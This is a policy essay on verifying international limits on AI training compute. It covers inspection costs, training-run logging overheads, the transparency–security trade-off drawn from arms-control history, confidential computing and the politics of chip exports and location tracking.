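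| 5×10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 15,900 | 3,100 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ | 31,700 | 1,540 | 2 |

These sizes span the caps that Koopmanschap and Barten list. Two inspectors could do the sampling for the highest cap, while the lowest would need more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. A government that lowered the cap to keep up with better algorithms would therefore pay more for inspections, as well as giving up more development.

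These numbers are rough. They would all triple if the average chip were three times as fast as an H100. But Shavit also assumes that a violator uses every chip at full speed, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that training commonly reaches about half the theoretical maximum. At that rate, a run would occupy twice as many chips, so inspectors would need half as many inspections.

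Inspectors are one of the cheaper parts of the system. Assuming, for illustration, that each costs $500,000 a year, Shavit's 232 inspectors would cost $116 million a year, less than the price of 4,000 H100s. Governments would probably share this cost through a joint body, as they do with the IAEA. They would also need people to examine transcripts, maintain the chip directory and monitor the factories. By Shavit's count, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training in 2023. Data-center operators would have to report chip transfers and would lose the use of chips during inspection.

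### Pauses, records and repeated work

AI companies and their cloud providers would pay most of the daily cost of producing evidence. Shavit names three running costs: pauses in training, storage for the transcripts, and the computing needed to check them. He expects all three to grow roughly in proportion to the compute a company uses.

Pausing chips to take snapshots hardly matters in a small cluster. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 314 chips in Shavit's example would pause about 31 times a day in total. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 10,000 pauses a day, and because the chips work in step, all of them may have to wait whenever one stops. Assuming each pause held up the cluster for one second, the company would lose nearly 12% of its training time.

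A company could avoid most of this lost training time by logging snapshots a tenth as often, which would reduce the loss to about 1.2%. Fewer chips would then hold evidence, so inspectors would have to check more chips. For a run the size of Grok 4, the estimated number of inspections would rise from 3,100 to about 11,300 a year. This is a good trade for frontier runs, because governments would pay for about eight more inspectors and a single company would recover a tenth of its training time.

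Storage is probably a smaller expense. A saved copy of a model's weights can take up terabytes, and the company has to keep its transcripts until inspectors have checked them. It has to keep them even for small experiments, because inspectors cannot tell from one piece of the weights whether it came from a small run or a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still describes the storage cost as small, and secrecy is the greater worry. Companies would also have to make their training repeatable by recording every random choice, which Shavit calls a significant technical challenge.

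Repeating an entire training run would cost as much as the original. If inspectors repeated only 1% of a run the size of Grok 4's, they would need about 160 H100 chips for a year at full speed, or 320 at half speed. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost between $5 million and $10 million. The governments could own the trusted cluster jointly or leave it to a third party.

The cost rises sharply if the inspecting party distrusts the other side's chips. Simulating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using the chip, according to one of the experts in the RAND paper. Checking 1% of a run this way would therefore take 100 times as much computing as the run. The paper suggests that the AI company could instead adapt its code to the inspecting party's hardware, which would shift much of the work to the company's engineers.

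### One percent or twenty

Shavit argues that companies would accept monitoring that adds 1% to the cost of training compute much more easily than monitoring that adds 20%, though both figures are hypothetical. The difference matters most for states, which can refuse to take part. Shavit thinks the history of arms control shows that the strictest possible checks may have limited value, because they can make states less likely to comply. He would choose the methods that detect violations most cost-effectively, and look for cheap tests that could trigger expensive ones when something seems wrong.

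A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $3 billion at $30,000 per chip. A 1% overhead would add $30 million, and a 20% overhead would add $600 million. For the whole stock of 20.2 million chips, those overheads would come to about $6 billion and $121 billion. These sums leave out buildings and electricity, and they overstate the cost to the extent that chips do work other than training.

If the overhead slowed training, a 90-day run would finish about one day late at 1% overhead and 18 days late at 20%. A delay that affected all competitors equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. But companies with different chips or larger clusters might lose more time than others, and a state might suspect that its rival had found a way to avoid the delay. Such differences would matter little at 1%, but at 20% they could become a reason to reject the agreement or leave it later.

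The snapshot example suggests that the system's design can determine whether the overhead is tolerable. A large cluster that logged snapshots every ten days could lose more than half of the 20% to pauses alone. Logging them every hundred days would bring the loss from pauses close to 1%.

### How ready the methods are

The most optimistic estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Its *Summary* (2026) of a paper by two of its researchers holds that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Checks built into the chips would take longer, because a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

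*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would require states to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and to build a data center that both sides had verified, much like Shavit's trusted cluster.

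This conclusion is compatible with MIRI's, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are computing. MIRI also acknowledges that outside measurements, such as power draw, are hard to protect against deliberate deception. Its claim of immediate readiness therefore applies to the chip directory, while most of Shavit's plan remains unfinished.

New chips might take longer than five years, since the estimates Ansari cites add up to between five and a half and eight years before enough of them reach data centers. Separate verification hardware could avoid some of that wait. But nobody has built such a system at full scale, and Harack and colleagues present five years as what serious effort might achieve, so the figure doesn't predict how long the work would take at the current pace.

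*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programs and staff interviews the easiest methods to introduce at short notice. They would place little burden on AI companies. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and if each spent half a day a year with inspectors, the company would lose 627 working days. The effectiveness of these methods is less clear, because a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and companies may need fewer employees as AI takes over more of the research. According to the paper, states could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

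The three groups disagree more about where to spend the money. MIRI recommends early research on secure chips and trusted computing equipment. The RAND paper agrees that checks built into chips would reveal the most about how the chips are used, but it finds that they also have the worst security problems, and suggests that states might start with methods that are closer to ready and turn to the chips later. Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can split a large run among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so their system has to cover small sites as well. The RAND paper considers only activities that use thousands of chips, and says that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. With that higher threshold, far fewer operators would have to pay.

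The reports share some authors, so their agreement is not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the paper behind MIRI's summary.

Spending on the remaining research has been tiny compared with the possible hardware costs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that most of the problems it lists were receiving little or no work in early 2025. It mentions $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware after a 2025 announcement. The total is at most about $14 million, or the price of 470 H100s. Any company or government that paid for more research would develop methods its rivals could also use, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others.

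## What inspections reveal besides compliance

A government might refuse inspections even if they cost nothing, because inspectors would learn more than whether it had complied. To judge whether a training run kept to a rule, they need access to chips, buildings or records. A rival can use the same access to learn where a country's computing is weak or how a company builds its models. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. They consider it the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of arming.

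### A model with one inspector

The model has two states, A and B, and A wants to prevent B from arming itself. In each period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arming. If the investment succeeds, B is stronger and A has to offer it more from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so when B is open to monitoring.

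Without an agreement, B arms, and A either tolerates this or spends resources to counter it. A already knows that B is arming, but B still stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

An agreement would save these costs. A can promise B part of the saving and withdraw it on catching B arming. If A can monitor B only from outside, B has no reason to cheat as long as

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

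- *δ* is how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now.
- *λ* is the chance that one period's investment succeeds.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects an investment that failed.
- *S* is what the agreement saves the two states together.
- *G* is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of one period's investment.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, since A learns of it either when B's new weapons appear or when A detects the attempt.

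Suppose, for illustration, that everything in dispute is worth 10 over time, and that a payoff in the next period counts for 90% of one now. A conflict would leave each state with 4, but B would get 6 if it were armed. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 20% of the time. Without an agreement, B gets 4, A gets about 5.64, and arming uses up the remaining 0.36. B's expected profit from cheating for one period is 0.26. For the possible loss of 0.36 to outweigh this profit, A must detect at least 76% of failed attempts, and this minimum is the transparency requirement.

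If A cannot reach 76% with satellites and spies, B has to let inspectors in, but their access must not help A so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. B could always refuse inspections and arm, so it needs at least 4.29 of the 10 to stay in the agreement. That leaves A with at most 5.71. If the necessary access raised A's conflict payoff from 4 to 5, A would still prefer the agreement. If it raised the payoff to 6, A would prefer conflict, and B would foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

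The model therefore has three results:

- If A can detect enough cheating from outside, the states can agree without inspections.
- If A needs access, and the access exposes little else, they can agree with inspections.
- If the access that would reassure A would also endanger B, they cannot agree.

When both states can arm and each can inspect the other, a severe trade-off between showing compliance and exposing other information is enough to prevent an agreement, even if only one state faces it. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if inspections missed some violations.

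That last result may not carry over to a pause in AI development. Coe and Vaynman reason that A can respond to cheating as well under an agreement as without one, but a country that had stopped its own training runs would have to restart them first. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make an agreement harder to keep. Power meters in data centers could produce many false alarms.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

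Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. To be sure that the programs had stopped, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programs and also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A state that closed a data center to inspectors could likewise be hiding either a forbidden training run or military work that the agreement allowed.

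Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and commercial aircraft factories could quickly switch to military use. Allied inspectors had verified such limits in defeated Germany, but Britain refused inspections of its own forces. Its military stocks had run so low that France, on seeing them, might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Inspections can therefore expose weakness as well as strength, and can weaken an ally's trust. A government that had exaggerated its computing power would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

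In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and sending inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. The 1972 SALT I agreement succeeded without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which could count silos and submarines but could not see the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers. A similar AI agreement would limit large data centers, which satellites can find, rather than the training runs inside them.

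*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more credit to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets. Both changes made inspections less necessary, and the history does not show which mattered more.

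The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is a closer precedent for AI, because the missiles were small and mobile enough to evade satellite detection. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow rejected these as a way for Americans to study its weapons. American officials later turned against them too, after considering what Soviet inspectors could learn about stealth technology and radar. Critics pointed out that the proposal would have opened even breakfast-cereal plants to Soviet inspectors.

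The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower method. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray device for the factory exit that could measure the second stage through the missile's closed canister. Inspectors could then tell whether a missile was banned without seeing its design. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets still complained later that the images were several centimeters larger than agreed.

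The device had changed, but Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide disorganization. When the head of the General Staff warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", the Politburo overruled him. This makes it hard to say how much the technology contributed to Soviet acceptance of inspections. AI companies may also object both to protect valuable secrets and to avoid embarrassment, and governments would have to tell the two motives apart.

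These cases are persuasive because officials described the trade-off in internal documents, where they had less reason to misrepresent their views. Public positions are a poorer guide because the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

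### Three inspections or seven

The same fear affected the talks on a nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the doubtful sites. American analysts believed Moscow's main worry was that inspectors might find new military targets. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

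AI negotiators would still have this argument if they used Shavit's formula to calculate how many chips to inspect, because they would first have to agree on how likely inspectors should be to catch a forbidden run. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections, and governments can't calculate which of the two is enough.

### Where data centers fall

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is to adopt. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability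 is low, and what they see reveals more about other things when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe apply the scales to 24 technologies, some of which changed position over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
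| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI except in its code, and states will not want to show code that could reveal the workings of many of their other systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done. This is a poor substitute for monitoring training runs, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its owner has copied it.

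Their verdict on military uses of AI does not settle the matter for data centers. Their cases exclude components such as microprocessors, though they expect that most of the technologies they left out would also be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Large data centers are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are computing. Whether inspectors would need to establish what a model was for depends on the rule: a ban on military training runs would require it, while a limit on all runs above a certain size would not.

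Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of vehicles. A compute cap would sacrifice much less, since companies could still train smaller models and use the ones they had. The cap would make data centers more like warships, which outsiders could judge by their size. But inspectors would still have to measure each training run and check that no supposedly separate job was part of it.

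Integration is a bigger problem for data centers than for nuclear plants. A nuclear plant usually stands apart from a country's other industries and forces, while a single computing cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence analysts and the military. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons was never meant for industrial competition over computing, factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason not to expect an AI agreement to work like a missile treaty, but inspectors could still count chips, so the objection bears more on what states would give up than on whether they could verify it.

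Governments could make inspections safer by keeping military and intelligence work out of the monitored buildings. The nuclear deal with Iran similarly covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. This omission was easier to accept because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which inspectors were watching elsewhere. An exempt data center, by contrast, could contain everything needed for a forbidden training run. The inspecting party would have to keep exempt sites small or find a way to look inside them.

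### What an inspector could learn

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He warns that monitors could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work, and how a company organizes its most valuable industrial process. The table lists what the records in Shavit's design could also disclose if inspectors saw them unprotected.

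| What inspectors collect | What it could reveal about a state | What it could reveal about a company |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | Total computing power and possible targets | Size and growth of its clusters |
| Chip use, power draw and outages | Speed of mobilization, bottlenecks and reliability | Efficiency and the dates of its runs |
| Network traffic | Sites with military or intelligence workloads | How it divides a model among chips |
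| Training transcripts | What its most advanced models can do | Model size, data and training methods |
| Advance declarations | When its capabilities may improve | Development and release schedule |

Some of what inspections reveal is no longer secret, and disclosure does harm only when a rival could not otherwise find out the information. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) points out that once commercial satellites show where a military base is, naming it as an inspection site reveals little. The same is true of the largest data centers. A complete chip directory would reveal more, because most chips are outside these known sites. It could also help a rival choose which sites to attack in a conflict.

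Inspections would probably hurt one side more than the other. In 1951, the CIA assessed who would learn more from inspections under a disarmament agreement. According to Coe and Vaynman, it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" in atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country. An AI agreement could be similarly uneven, because the leading country's training methods would be worth more to the follower than the follower's would be to the leader. In Gan's main scenario, most of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so careless inspections could shorten the lead that a mutual pause was supposed to hold constant.

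Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less dangerous for open societies than for secretive governments, because a free press has already reported much of what inspectors would find and private companies own many of the sites. This openness helps the United States less in AI than in most fields, because the companies' own methods are among the secrets most worth protecting. Koonin, however, expects an AI treaty to burden open societies more, because outsiders can see whether they comply.

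### Proving compliance without showing the model

A technical solution would have to show the inspecting party whether the inspected party complied, and reveal nothing else. Vaynman calls the necessary property demonstrable control, meaning that the parties can limit what a monitoring tool collects and the inspected party can see that the limit works. Human inspectors fail this test because the inspected party can confiscate their notes but can't make them forget what they saw. A fixed camera does better because the parties can agree on its resolution and line of sight. Daley would apply the same requirement to the whole system, so the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

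Nuclear researchers have worked on how to verify warheads without revealing sensitive details. An information barrier removes those details from a measurement before anyone sees it. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two objects match without revealing their physical characteristics. The INF treaty's X-ray device applied the same principle more simply.

Shavit's logging design could do the same for a training run. The trusted cluster would check the company's transcript against the hashes and the rule, and would output only a yes or a no.

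Every step in this procedure has a weakness. A hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true when hashed. Shavit's check on transcripts is unfinished. The cluster's builder could rig its results or hide a channel that leaks the records. To rule this out, each side would want to examine the machines, which could reveal secrets about the hardware. Vaynman notes that well-known and even outdated equipment is easier to trust for this reason. A cluster of older chips might therefore be more acceptable, but it would take longer to repeat the work.

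A "no" could mean a violation, a faulty machine or an incomplete record, and the inspecting party would want to know which. Daley's agreement would let monitors request further access when the evidence suggested a violation. The company would then face the kind of disclosure that the cluster was supposed to prevent, so the parties would have to negotiate limits on further access in advance.

The governments could have a third party inspect the cluster. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would in principle remove the trade-off, because the third party would see everything and report only whether the state had complied. But each side would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. States have reason to doubt this, because the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Daley proposes a secretariat that the two powers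 govern jointly, which would let each watch for bias but would also give each people inside the secretariat.

### What a rival could infer anyway

Narrow answers may still reveal more than the parties intend. Daley argues that the AI systems that help detect a forbidden run also help extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of compliance reports may show how often a company runs experiments. Combined with data on power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and chip deliveries, the reports may show when the next model is due or how fast a state could expand its computing. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them years later with better systems, so the inspected party has to guess what future AI will be able to find in them.

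Vaynman had raised a similar concern in 2021. As a rival's analysis improves, a state becomes less sure what it needs to hide and may refuse to share even harmless data. AI can also help the inspected party deceive its inspectors with fake images or with data designed to fool their software. The inspectors would then need more access to be as confident as before, which would expose more secrets.

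How serious the leak is depends on the secret. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand of them would fit into 125 bytes, while a saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes. If only these answers left the cluster, no analysis could reconstruct the model from them. A schedule contains much less information, and the dates of the answers might be enough to reveal it. Daley's objection is therefore strong for timing and mobilization but weak for a model's weights. Narrow answers can protect the weights and methods, which companies may care about most, but are less able to hide mobilization, which may matter more to governments.

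Less frequent reports would hide more of the schedule. If a company received one combined answer every three months, a rival could not tell when in that period each run took place. But a 90-day run might then be over before anyone learned of it. The more time a government needs to respond to a violation, the more frequent the reports must be, even though this reveals more of the schedule.

Daley expects such remedies to create political trouble too. Every limit on what inspectors see leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. During the Cold War, American hawks similarly rejected the level of monitoring that the Soviet Union would accept. But an agreement does not need certainty. In the model's example, 76% was enough, and the INF treaty went ahead although both governments knew that some cheating could go undetected.

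It is still "conjecture", in Daley's words, that computing can be monitored this way against a determined state. The RAND paper's doubts about the security of current chips apply here too, because a state that can tamper with a chip can falsify the records at their source. It is also unclear whether two rivals would ever trust the same cluster. A government could more easily find out how much the reports would reveal, by giving its own intelligence analysts a year of compliance reports from a domestic cluster and seeing how much of the cluster's work they could reconstruct.

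Negotiators of the INF treaty benefited from this kind of preparation. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a full-scale site to test the inspection equipment during the talks. That equipment had to tell two missiles apart at a factory gate, whereas equipment for AI would have to measure the work of thousands of chips, which can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one without visible change.

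## What AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers gain or lose

A government can order its companies to accept inspections, but companies that expect to lose from them can lobby against the order or delay the engineering work that inspections require. They are less likely to do so if joining the agreement leaves them better off than staying out, which means the benefits must depend on joining. More secure chips give an AI company no reason to let inspectors in, because they help it whether or not its government signs.

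### AI companies

An AI company gains most from limits that also bind its rivals. Shavit expects that some companies would rather not develop a particular capability but feel forced to when less scrupulous rivals are working on it. If a rule makes them all wait, none loses customers to the others.

Some of what companies lose may also be temporary. Making a model less prone to accidents can require an investment that no company will make while its competitors skip it. Shavit argues that once a rule has forced the investment, a company may prefer to sell the safer model, so it has less reason to cheat later. This doesn't apply to a compute cap, because a company gives up a larger model for as long as the cap lasts.

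Companies also have a stake in each other's safety. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, and warns that it could put every AI company's future at risk, whoever caused it. But executives may not weigh that risk impartially. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that these leaders probably see enormous personal rewards in continuing to develop it. If so, they will tend to underestimate the risk of a disaster and overestimate the burden of preventing one.

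Companies that already hold back would like credit for it, but outsiders cannot check what they have given up. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help each other verify them. This would show what a company had trained, but it could not rule out other training. To get full credit, the company would have to account for all its chips. In the meantime, it could publish the rules it would follow if its competitors verifiably did the same. A company making this promise would give up little until its competitors agreed, and the promise is more believable than one to stop alone, like the one Anthropic dropped in 2026.

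A company has to weigh these gains against delay, exposure and the loss of any lead it has. The exposure may be smaller than companies claim. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how computing and data affect performance. But the institute would let companies withhold some recent breakthroughs, which are what a leading company most wants to protect. That exception may be harder to allow under monitoring, because an inspector needs current records to judge a current training run.

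Under a cap, a company in second place may gain, because it can catch up while the leader has to wait. The leader therefore needs a larger benefit in return, or a rule that sets it back less. Fist and colleagues propose a milder way to slow, or "pace", development. The government would define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed that threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. It could keep selling its products, even more widely than before. A company whose whole plan was to automate research before anyone else would lose more.

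The institute is not certain that pacing is worth its disadvantages. It therefore recommends preparations that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be small, and that would not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. One is to speed up the development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. Companies could support this without yet accepting any limit.

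### Benefits that need no treaty

Customers already pay for some of the technology that monitoring could use. Confidential computing uses a chip's security features to keep data private while the chip processes it. Harack, who led the Oxford report on verification, notes that chipmakers developed confidential computing for commercial purposes and that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used such technology in a demonstration. Each side could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organization, without revealing any organization's data to the others.

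An AI company could also use confidential computing to give auditors more access. Most evaluators can only question a model and read its answers, but this method could let them run tests on the weights or the training data without taking a copy. Customers could check which model was answering them and be more confident that nobody was copying their data. A cloud provider could show a client that the client's data had never left the chips. Shavit suggests that governments encourage this through procurement, for example with FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

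Harack also expects lower compliance costs, because firms could use one verification system to prove compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements. This is plausible where the rules require similar evidence, but the savings would be smaller if each government insisted on its own equipment, as rival governments might.

Commercial customers will probably not pay for all the security a treaty needs. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China. A bank that rents chips mainly wants protection from hackers and a dishonest operator, while a government that inspects a rival has to worry about the chips' owner, which may have help from a national intelligence service. The extra security would make little difference to the bank, so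 governments would have to pay for it or require it.

| Benefit | Who gains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Models that are harder to steal | AI companies | Secure chips, which customers already want |
| Proof that data stayed private | Cloud providers and their clients | Confidential computing |
| Deeper audits that do not give the model away | AI companies | Confidential computing and a trusted auditor |
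| Credit for restraint | Cautious AI companies | An account of all the company's chips |
| Restraint by domestic rivals | AI companies | National law |
| Restraint by foreign rivals | AI companies | An international agreement |
| Sales that governments now forbid | Chipmakers and cloud providers | Governments that accept monitoring in place of a ban |

### The market-access argument

Chipmakers gain little from restraint among AI companies, and a cap could reduce demand for their products. Shavit hopes monitoring would let them resume sales that governments have banned for fear of misuse. This would work only if a government relaxed its ban because of the monitoring, buyers accepted monitored chips, and the sales were worth more than the cost of monitoring.

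Chipmakers have shown they will pay for access to the Chinese market. In August 2025, President Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from high-end chips sold in China in exchange for export approvals (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, and 15% of that would be $360 million. This is more than 25 times the roughly $14 million in grants and expected funding that the RAND paper identified for monitoring devices and related hardware.

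But when Washington began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip, case by case in January 2026, it asked for money rather than monitoring. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. None of these conditions would show what the chips computed after delivery. The licenses also required sellers to identify the final users and prevent unauthorized remote access, but Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that such promises are very hard to verify inside China, where shell companies can hide the real buyer.

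Chipmakers may therefore find it cheaper to lobby for access than to earn it through monitoring. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the senator's bill to give American buyers priority. Congress left the bill out of the 2025 defense package. If Banks's figure is right, a 15% share of one quarter's licensed sales would have cost Nvidia about 70 times as much.

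The Chinese government then became the larger obstacle. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US limits, but sold only about $50 million worth in one quarter of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Huang said Nvidia could not offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). The stronger H200 also met resistance. In November 2026, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each.

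Beijing had at least two reasons to hold Chinese companies back from buying American chips. It wanted them to buy domestic processors, and it suspected that American chips allowed hidden access. Monitoring could address only the suspicion, and only if China trusted it. A government that wants its own chip industry may refuse foreign chips even when it believes they are safe.

The sales at stake have also become much less important to Nvidia since 2021, though they still have some value. China provided 26% of its revenue in 2021 and under 8% in the first nine months of 2025. The $2.4 billion in licensed sales made up about 2% of revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips and has not said why. Huang has estimated the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion, according to Head Topics'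 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Even that is less than half of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in that quarter.

### Location checks and hidden access

Proposals to track chips test more directly how chipmakers and buyers react to monitoring. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to verify where their advanced chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, based on signal delays. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with an identity that is hard to fake. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server.

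This is much less than monitoring training runs would require, because a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Chipmakers still objected. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. By then, Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for data centers that could show which country a chip was in.

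A chipmaker has a reason not to investigate smuggling closely, since it has already been paid by the time someone smuggles a chip. *Transformer* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Checking where chips are located costs the chipmaker money and may reduce its sales.

Nvidia's security objection deserves more weight. When politicians suggested in 2025 that exported chips should have kill switches that would let someone disable them remotely, the company replied that hackers could exploit any such feature. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it wrote, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against secret features and remote control, but a weaker one against a published logging mechanism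 that cannot stop the chip. Shavit recommends open-source security hardware so that distrustful buyers can look for backdoors themselves.

Buyers may still wonder whether further rules will follow. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). To a foreign buyer, this would look much like the kill switch Nvidia had ruled out.

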